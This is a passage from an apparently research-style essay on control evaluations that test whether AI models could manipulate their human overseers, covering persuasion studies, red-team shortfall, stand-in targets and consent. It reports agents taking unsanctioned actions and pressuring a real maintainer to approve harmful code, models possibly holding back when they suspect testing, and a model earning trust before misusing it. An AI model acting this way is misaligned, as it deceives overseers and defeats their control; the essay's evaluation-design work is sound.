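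The benchmark also measures how well the simulated user resists. Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance, with a correlation of −0.89. But both scores are ratings of the same simulated conversations, and GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, so the correlation can't show that a person would have given way. The judge also read the tested model's private reasoning, which the simulated user never saw, so some of what it scored as manipulation could not have influenced the user.

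Counting persuasion techniques can also fail to separate manipulation from ordinary good advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations and labelled the persuasion techniques in the models' replies. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 labelled replies, compared with 63% of human Reddit comments on the same questions. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of the models' replies. Because nearly every reply contained a technique, checking for one can't identify the replies that would mislead an overseer.

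In Akbulut and colleagues' tests with simulated participants, the model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its responses, about twice the rate with real people, so simulations may not accurately measure even how often a model tries to manipulate people. Their AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of cases. A skilled manipulator would probably produce more of the hard cases.

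The cues also didn't consistently predict success. In the human conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. Either way, a developer who trained a model to use fewer cues could lower its benchmark score without making it less able to change minds.

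### Results in recent system cards

The AI company Anthropic has tested whether "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, can run an influence campaign. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing published in July 2026, Anthropic said that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model refused to take part.

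In the less reassuring September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. It also said that the targets were simulated and that the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. A saturated test can show that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but it can't put an upper bound on that skill.

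Both results concern campaigns, whose success depends on planning and volume as well as on persuading individuals. An overseer, by contrast, faces a model that already has her attention and knows her work. Opus 5's refusals would also not count in a control evaluation.

Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low score on a manipulation test might therefore mean that the model recognised the test and held back.

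### Average shifts and rare acts

An average shift in opinion can hide the few people who would take a harmful step. Imagine 1,000 overseers who each rate their willingness to approve an unsafe request at 40 out of 100, and who would approve it only if that rating reached 80. Model A raises everyone's rating by 5 points, to 45, so nobody approves. Model B raises ten people's ratings by 50 points, to 90, and has no effect on the other 990. Its average shift is only half a point, a tenth of Model A's, but ten people approve the request.

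A typical trial would probably miss Model B's effect. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and their ratings also drift for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error on the difference between the averages is then nearly two points either way, too wide to detect a half-point shift. Counting approvals would reveal the problem, since there would be about ten in one group and none in the other. But a trial with only 100 people talking to the model would still have a 37% chance of including nobody who was susceptible.

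Akbulut and colleagues counted people who changed instead of averaging their scores, which avoids part of this problem. But their method counts a move from 49 to 51 as a flip and leaves out a much larger move from 5 to 45. Besides counting harmful acts, a control evaluation should record how far each person moved, because a few very large shifts are a warning even if nobody in the trial committed a harmful act.

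The few susceptible overseers matter more when the model can choose whom to approach. If 1% of overseers would be persuaded by Model B, a company with 50 overseers has about a 40% chance of employing at least one such person. If the model could identify that person, it would not need to persuade anyone else.

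## Checking whether human red teamers are outmatched

A developer can check directly whether the red team is as good at manipulation as the model by having each try to persuade similar people of the same thing and comparing the results. If the model does better, the red team's failures are weak evidence that the model would fail too. The difference in skill between them is the red-team shortfall.

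### What a fair check needs

Beating untrained volunteers with nothing to gain is weak evidence that a model would beat a professional red team, so the developer should recruit the best persuaders it can find and pay them for results. They need time to research the subject and practise in the format they will use, since someone who is brilliant in person may be mediocre in a chat window. The red teamers and the model should then make the same request through the same channel, with a computer randomly assigning participants to one or the other.

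The results should also cover each red teamer separately. If one member of a team of twenty is as persuasive as the model, she could carry out the attacks herself, but the team's average would not reveal this. Comparing individuals takes many conversations. Suppose the model talks 40% of stand-ins into some harmless act, and the developer wants to show that one red teamer is less than 5 percentage points worse. Even if she is exactly as good as the model, she and the model would each need about 1,650 conversations to have a 90% chance of showing it at 95% confidence. At 14 minutes each, her conversations would take nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

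### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this check in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. They randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, a persuasive AI model or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

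In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

The 295 human persuaders ranged from ordinary volunteers to champion debaters. The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also held about five practice conversations each. The 19 professional canvassers in the third experiment came from a British fundraising firm and had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

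AI moved people further than every group did:

| Human persuaders | Relevant experience | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None required | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraising | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | A four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debating | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | As above, plus practice against AI | 4.1 |

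These are large differences for a single conversation. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and AI moved them by nearly 13, almost twice as much.

The tournament winners were amateurs, yet they came about as close to matching AI as the canvassers did. A good record in a related job may therefore qualify someone for a text-based red team no better than a good tryout result does.

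AI still led the debaters by 4.1 points after they were coached. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. This was the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were. Months of training might achieve more, but a developer who relies on that would have to show it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the estimate for AI. The individual estimates are noisy because the researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of humans, or roughly 50 for each canvasser. If people's ratings vary by 20 points for unrelated reasons, 50 conversations can measure one canvasser's effect only to within about 5 points either way.

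But noise pushes estimates up as well as down, so a person who was truly as persuasive as AI would have about an even chance of scoring above it. None of the 318 people did, so there were probably few such people, if any. This reasoning is weaker for estimates from a mixed-effects model, which the researchers used for their main results. That kind of model pulls each person's estimate towards the average, so someone exceptional may not stand out.

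The leads in the table are also averages across several AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so people testing that model would trail it by more than the table suggests. Anthropic and other companies have since released newer models.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to changing behaviour. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers should have been strong opponents, because their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

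In the November version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In the June version, the increases were 17.2 and 6.4 pence, and the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers ran from zero to nearly 13 pence. AI's lead was clear even in June, but the claim that it was three times as effective is less certain, because that ratio depends on the canvassers' small and imprecisely estimated effect.

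When an overseer can only approve or refuse, the share of people who gave anything may be more informative than the average gift, because gift size has no equivalent in that decision. In the June analysis, the share who gave was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers. The rest of AI's lead came from larger gifts.

### Why AI won

The AI models wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for humans, so they could include many more factual claims. A conversation with an unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Making more claims was associated with greater persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate.

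A correlation between group averages usually looks much tighter than one between individual conversations, and long replies may persuade for reasons other than the facts in them. So Hackenburg and colleagues also limited AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, to match the debaters. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

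People also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, by about 12 points in each case. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much. This fits the idea that the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them information. But the limits changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

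Well-prepared humans were therefore about as persuasive as AI when both wrote at the same length and speed. A human red team has some hope of catching up, because a control evaluation need not impose the experiment's restrictions. The experiment's human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, and the conversation ended if either side did nothing for four minutes. A red team could spend weeks preparing detailed answers and have several people work on each message. It would still need to reply quickly enough to pass for the model, because a long wait could make the stand-in suspicious. Having an AI write the messages would solve the speed problem, but the AI would then be part of the red team, which would create other problems.

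The developer can't slow the model down during the check to make the contest with human red teamers even, because the result would then apply only to a model deployed under the same limits.

More information doesn't always make a model more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in the UK. Models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to the individual made little difference. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall benefit. The instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. It raised support for its position by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 when the researchers simply asked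 it to persuade.

Testing a model with only one set of instructions could therefore underestimate how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues told every model in their first three experiments to rely on information. If some of those models would have done better with other instructions, AI's true lead is larger than the one they measured.

### Earlier studies found a smaller lead, or none

Schoenegger and others had already found in May 2025 that AI was more persuasive than paid human persuaders, although those humans weren't experts. The updated version of their paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), describes a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, tried to steer each quiz taker towards one of the two answers. Quiz takers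 earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

People chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. The gap was much wider for wrong answers (45.7% with Claude and 35.4% with a human) than for correct ones (88.6% and 85.1%).

The results for wrong answers are more relevant here because the persuader was working against the listener's interests. They also suggest that a comparison based on honest persuasion could make a red team look better than it is. One result favoured the humans, as Claude's influence weakened during the quiz and theirs did not.

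*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for AI. In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. In a second experiment on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

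Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the work has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih suggests that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because they encountered it in a scientific study, in which case it might be less persuasive elsewhere. That is possible, although the chatbot was no less persuasive when it claimed to be human.

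A broader review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and reached a similar result. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero.

This average is a poor guide to how a current model would compare with a red team. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven came from tests of a single written message. In the large study that Simon describes, conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than single messages, depending on the model. Three estimates came from the quiz and the Yale University experiments above, so the review partly repeats that evidence.

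The studies also disagreed with one another much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that included the type of AI, the topic and whether there was a conversation. In that model, AI did better in conversation, but the GPT-3 family also ranked above GPT-4. Neither finding is reliable, because the model was based on only 12 estimates.

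In August 2025, three of the Yale researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, compared four newer models with a campaign video and got a different result. The models raised support for the college fees policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video, and each model raised it more than the video did.

Better models are one explanation, but the replies had also become longer. In the earlier experiments, the chatbot had instructions to use simple language, listen and build rapport, and it wrote about 260 to 280 words in a typical five-turn conversation. That is a little over 50 words per reply, almost the same length at which AI only tied with the coached debaters. In the newer experiment, the chatbots wrote 614 words in a typical conversation. The earlier tie may therefore have been due as much to short replies as to weaker models.

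Neither Yale comparison shows how AI would do against a live red teamer, since a video can't answer questions. The older ties still show how a developer could wrongly conclude that its human red team was good enough, if it gave the model the wrong instructions or limited it to short messages.

### How far the comparison applies to overseers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. Humans might do better by voice or in person, where rapport may count for more. That possibility matters less for a control evaluation than for politics, because a model inside a company will usually communicate with overseers by text, and the red teamer who plays the model has to do the same.

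The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. AI's lead might not hold against a human the listener already knows and trusts, such as a colleague. But the red teamer's job is to imitate the model, and overseers may come to trust the model after months of useful work. If a red teamer has only an afternoon with each person standing in for an overseer, the comparison between strangers could understate how much less persuasive she is than the model.

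Persuading people about policy or charity is very different from persuading engineers about software. An engineer can test claims about code, so a model that makes many inaccurate ones might soon lose credibility. But she can't check 37 claims about each of forty changes in one morning, so a model's ability to write a lot quickly could give it a larger advantage when the reader is short of time.

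The biggest difference is that no participant had a duty to refuse. Someone who changes her mind about the pension age, or gives 30 pence to Save the Children, breaks no rule and endangers nobody. An overseer who hands over a password may know that she could lose her job. If her resistance comes from her promises, more facts might not move her, and AI's lead could shrink. But a long and detailed technical case might convince her that the request is within the rules. Even the quiz doesn't settle this, because the people who chose wrong answers didn't know the answers were wrong.

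A developer could also look for different experts. Debaters and fundraisers mostly argue openly for a cause, whereas some security testers are paid to talk employees into breaking the rules. Such a tester might lose an argument about the monarchy to an AI model and still be better than the model at persuading someone to reveal a password.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes typical professionals from people at the peak of human ability, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at in-person political discussion, and ranks superhuman persuasion above both. The people in these experiments weren't necessarily at that peak, so AI's lead over them doesn't show that it has passed the best humans at everything. But few companies could fill a red team with people that skilled.

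### The sceptical case

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can change people's minds in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much as some fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future.

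Others find the same gap between experiments and the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see signs of it working, and he finds none. Linch also thinks current models probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab, and considers AI's persuasive ability much less well understood than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

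Limited attention is a strong objection to applying the experiments to elections, because the experiments pay people to read what the AI writes, while a campaign has to compete for their time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to get outside a paid survey. The objection is weaker for AI oversight, because overseers are also paid to read what the AI writes. An engineer who works with an AI assistant may spend more than 14 minutes with it early in her workday.

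The lack of visible effects in politics is also less reassuring for a company. A political campaign has to change thousands of votes to matter, and its opponents watch for manipulation. Inside a company, one approval may be enough, and it may look like any other. AI's effects on opinions faded considerably in the months after the experiments, but an approval can cause harm within a day.

Simon's other point, that established views are hard to shift, does apply to overseers. A security engineer who has refused a certain kind of request for ten years won't easily start granting it. But many approvals don't involve a settled view. Until the request arrives, an overseer often has no opinion on whether to accept a new software library or give a program access to another folder. The model may then be her main source of information.

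Simon also separates persuasion from manipulation. Most of these experiments didn't, so AI's lead at manipulation could be smaller or larger than the published figures. The quiz, the main evidence on deception, suggests a larger lead, but it involved one older model and untrained humans.

These doubts leave it uncertain whether AI would beat a skilled red team at manipulating overseers, but a developer has to show that it wouldn't. If nobody has compared the two on a task similar to the real one, the developer has no upper bound on the model's manipulation, even though the model may be weaker than the red team.

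Since the experiments with experts, a red team's professional record is no longer enough by itself to show that the team can match the model, because people with excellent records lost to AI at a task close to their own profession. The developer now needs to compare the red team with the model directly on a task close to the overseer's, such as a mock access request, with the model free to write as much and as fast as it would in deployment. If the results can't rule out that the red team is less persuasive, the safety case should assume the largest gap consistent with them.

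## Choosing the people who stand in for overseers

A red team as persuasive as the model can still report a misleadingly low success rate if its targets are harder to manipulate than the real overseers. The targets can be paid participants, the company's staff, or language models simulating people.

Paid participants, employees and simulated people differ greatly in the time and money they require. A study of 15,000 trials, which would support a yearly limit of 1% across 50 decisions, would take 3,500 hours of the stand-ins' time at 14 minutes per trial. Paid participants would cost £35,000 at £10 an hour. Employees would spend about two working years in total. In a company of 1,000, each would face 15 attempts, and by the end most would know what to expect. Simulated people would require only computing time.

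| | Paid participants | Own staff | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Moderate, and thousands are available | High, and numbers are limited | Low |
| Realism | Real people without an overseer's knowledge, duties or job to lose | Closest to the real overseers | Depends on how well the simulation matches people |
| Ethical limits | Consent, debriefing, no real threats | The same, plus pressure from the employer | Few |
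| Likely error | Either way: they have less to lose than an overseer, but they know they are in a study | Risk looks too low if volunteers are more careful than their colleagues or expect an attack | Either way, depending on the model, but large changes of mind tend to be too rare |

### The most susceptible employee

The stand-ins should be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible overseer, and a random sample of employees usually won't include anyone that susceptible. Suppose 1 employee in 200 is highly susceptible. A random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of including no such person. Testers would need a sample of 598 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

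A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the result is still an average. Suppose 1 in 200 people can be persuaded half the time and everyone else always refuses. The average success rate is then 0.25%, but a model that could identify and target only the susceptible people would succeed 50% of the time, or 200 times as often.

A company with only 50 overseers could test all of them, but one attempt on each reveals very little about any individual. If someone refuses once, the 95% upper limit on her chance of giving way is 95%, because a person who gives way 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of refusing. Fifty refusals from fifty people put a limit of about 6% on their average chance of giving way, but each individual's limit is still 95%. Testers would need 59 refusals from one person to lower her limit to 5%, and she would notice the pattern long before the 59th attempt.

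The same arithmetic applies to a real incident from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cyber skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

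Counted as one trial of human resistance, that refusal leaves an upper limit of 95%. The other runs don't lower it, because most of them involved no attempt to manipulate anyone. AISI says that several of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded, and that they were stopped by alert people rather than by a technical safeguard that could be relied on against a more capable agent. It also says it doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

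### What phishing trials show about staff

Many companies already test their staff with simulated phishing emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, each employee was due to receive one simulated email a month, from a set of ten. Those who clicked a link saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, an error page.

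Training lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Inattention may be one reason, since more than half of the training page sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

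The content of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Stand-ins who refuse one request may therefore agree to another, so testers need to try several. Persistence also mattered, as the share of employees who had clicked on at least one link rose from 9.7% after one month to 56% after eight.

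The results also suggest that a minority of employees are especially susceptible. One person failed every time, and about 3.5% of employees failed four or more times, compared with the roughly 1% expected if everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email. Some of the difference may come from how much of their email people read.

Two earlier studies with a different company also cast doubt on training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training people who had clicked could make them more susceptible to phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that compulsory training didn't help the most susceptible employees, and that susceptibility had more to do with inattention than with lack of knowledge. Expertise may therefore protect a busy overseer less than one would expect.

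Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Such reporting works when an attacker writes to many people, but a model might approach only one.

These failure rates don't carry over to overseers, because clicking a link takes a second and most approvals take longer. But longer scrutiny doesn't always protect an overseer who relies on the model to answer her questions. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. The advice to companies was to have staff check AI output outside the chat. If the real overseers can do that, the stand-ins should have the same tools and no better ones.

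### Finding susceptible stand-ins

Testers could look for susceptible people by giving a large group a harmless test request and keeping those who agree. Suppose 1 person in 200 agrees half the time and everyone else agrees 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 recruits, about 25 susceptible people and 100 others would agree. A second request to those 125 would leave about 12 susceptible people and one other.

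Only paid participants are numerous enough for this screening, and it yields only 13 stand-ins. If all of them then refused the harmful request in the real test, the 95% upper limit on the manipulation's average success rate against them would still be about 21%. The screening might also select for the wrong weakness. Ho and colleagues found that avoiding one phishing email did not strongly predict whether someone would avoid the next. People who give in over a charity petition may not be the ones who would give in over a software update.

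### Telling stand-ins about the model

Overseers know they are working with an AI. If stand-ins think their partner is human, or aren't sure, the result may be wrong, and the evidence conflicts on which direction the error would go.

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, describes experiments on everyday questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone talked with a language model, but some believed they were talking with another participant. Tomaino reports that those who knew their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position they thought was fixed.

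In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a model argued with 955 people, each of whom held a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief, against that belief. The researchers found no significant difference in how persuasive the model was when they described it as an AI and when they described it as an expert.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for COVID-19 conspiracy theories. People's confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points out of 100 when they thought they were debating a human and by 7 when they knew it was an AI. They also considered the supposed human more neutral. The researchers suspect that people have become warier of AI, especially on health.

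The results are too mixed to calculate a reliable correction for stand-ins who mistake their AI partner for a human. Telling them that their partner is an AI avoids the problem.

Telling people what an AI is trying to do can make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their views by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label made little difference because at least 98% of people in every group recognised that they were talking with a chatbot. When people were also shown the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

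A stand-in who knows the model will try to manipulate her could therefore be much harder to persuade than an overseer who doesn't. A developer can't correct for this by doubling the measured success rate, because the halving was an average across 60 policy issues and may not apply to an access request.

Some other preparation also seems to help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did an exercise playing the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI, although the result was only just statistically significant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people warned about a model's political bias rated the model as less persuasive. If a company prepares its overseers like this, it can prepare the stand-ins too. But stand-ins warned minutes before the test would remember the warning better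 than overseers who heard it months ago, so the test would overstate how well the warning protects overseers.

### How well simulated people predict real ones

Language models can stand in for thousands of overseers without putting any real person at risk, but they don't respond to persuasion as people do.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models using posts and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Each model played the person who had posted and judged whether each reply would change that person's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

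The models made very different mistakes. GLM-4.7 rejected 62% of the replies that had changed someone's view, so a control evaluation with GLM-4.7 as the stand-in could make a manipulative system look much safer than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 75% of the replies that had failed, which makes it the more cautious choice for an upper bound, but it still rejected about one in six of the successful replies. Combining several models might not help much, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with people and so probably share some errors.

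*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared each simulated person with the real person it was based on. The researchers asked 391 British participants for their opinions on three subjects, such as universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant using that person's demographic details, personality scores and original opinions. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in either direction.

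But the averages hid the fact that simulated people changed their opinions more often than real people, and by less. Most models also put too few people at the extremes. This might be acceptable in a study of average opinion, but it is a serious flaw in a control evaluation, because the person who approves a harmful request may be the rare one who changes their opinion a lot.

The models also needed people's original opinions as input. When they had to generate those opinions themselves, all six failed to produce realistic changes, and the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Before simulating the real overseers, a developer would therefore have to survey their views on the decisions in question.

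Simulations can also find effects that aren't there. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which reviews ways of validating simulated participants, reports that models produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in human samples. This kind of error would make a safety case more cautious, but it might also cause a model that could not manipulate anyone to fail the evaluation.

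Simulated people are still useful for practice and for choosing which attacks to try on humans. Before using the success rate of attacks on them in an upper bound, a developer would have to show that they give in at least as often as real people on the same task, including the people who give in most easily.

### Consent and debriefing

Volunteers must consent to take part, but fully explaining the study beforehand would make many of them harder to manipulate. The usual compromise is to tell them that the study involves some deception and explain the rest afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which students discussed reasoning questions with AI advisers, some of which argued for the wrong answer. The researchers told the students in the consent form that some deception was necessary and that they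 would be fully debriefed at the end.

Staff need more protection because it is hard to refuse an employer. UC San Diego Health told employees that phishing simulations took place but not when. It assured them that the results would not affect their employment, and the outside researchers saw only anonymised data. The only debriefing was the training page. These measures may be enough for a fake email about vacation policy, but a long conversation designed to exploit someone's weaknesses calls for explicit consent and a proper explanation afterwards.

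A company could ask staff to agree to unannounced tests at some point over the next year. They would know an attack might come, but most days would have none, so they would have less reason to be on guard than volunteers in a one-hour study. Someone outside their line of management should hold the results. People selected because they are easy to manipulate need particular care, since they will learn this unwelcome fact in the debriefing.

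Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView without users' knowledge or consent, to see whether AI could change people's views. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the AI's invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used a language model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so they could tailor comments to each user.

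The researchers said that a university ethics committee had approved their experiment and that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants have to know about the potential risks, even low ones.

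Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Secrecy had given them realistic targets, but it also left them with evidence they couldn't use. A developer who secretly manipulated its own staff could likewise end up with results it couldn't show a regulator, and with employees who no longer trusted its tests.

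Less intrusive methods were available that did not deceive the forum's users. Chen, Chen and Li used replies already posted there, and Pohl and colleagues showed comments from the forum to paid participants.

Testers also have to keep their experiments away from people who never agreed to take part. The software maintainer in the July incident was not a volunteer. AISI is now restricting internet access further in its cyber tests and adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

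### Threats and bribes

Even with consent, testers can't offer a volunteer a life-changing bribe or threaten to expose a real secret. They could ask her to imagine either one, or let her win a few pounds for breaking a rule in a game, but she would know that neither her job nor her reputation was at risk. Her behavior would therefore be weak evidence of what she would do if the bribe or threat were real.

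Simulated targets avoid the ethical problem of threatening people, but they may be least reliable for testing threats. Chen, Chen and Li found that models gave emotional appeals less weight than people did. If the same is true of threats, a simulated overseer would resist some threats that would make a frightened person give in, and the evaluation would underestimate the risk. Without human data to check the simulation against, a safety case has little basis for claiming that an overseer would resist a serious threat. It has to rely instead on barriers that one frightened person can't remove, such as a second approval from someone the model can't reach.

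## Allowing for months of working together

Most experiments so far gave the persuader a few minutes with a stranger, but an overseer may spend half her working week with the same system. According to Anthropic, people who use its programming agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it. Over 26 weeks that comes to 520 hours, more than 2,200 times the length of a 14-minute conversation. The agent spends much of that time working rather than talking, but a red team that gets one short session with each stand-in still has far less contact than the model would.

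### What changes after the first conversation

Over months of shared work, the system builds a track record and may remember things about the person, who comes to depend on its output. The system can also choose when to make a request, and can work up to a large request through a series of small ones.

The evidence for these differences is uneven. There is some experimental evidence that timing matters, from a study of how people approve an agent's commands. Trust and dependence seem to grow with use, though most of that evidence is correlational. Memory made little difference in the one large trial that switched it on and off, and there is hardly any evidence on the effect of small steps.

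A good track record is a sensible reason to trust an honest system. If all 500 of an agent's changes have been sound, the rule given earlier for a record without failures gives a 501 in 502 chance that the next one will be too. But that rule holds only if the system isn't choosing which change will be the bad one. A system that meant to misuse an overseer's trust would have good reason to do sound work first, so its record would be genuine and a monitor would find nothing wrong with it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

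Working with a system for months can also protect the overseer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. An engineer who works with a system for months has a better chance of discovering false claims, because some of them lead to code that fails.

Dassanayake and colleagues worry that a model with memory could build up a profile of an employee and tailor its approach to her. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some participants in a four-week trial a model that could see their earlier chats. Those participants noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for the others, but the added memory had little or no effect on most of what the researchers measured.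 However, they were measuring feelings such as attachment, and the model wasn't trying to use what it knew against anyone.

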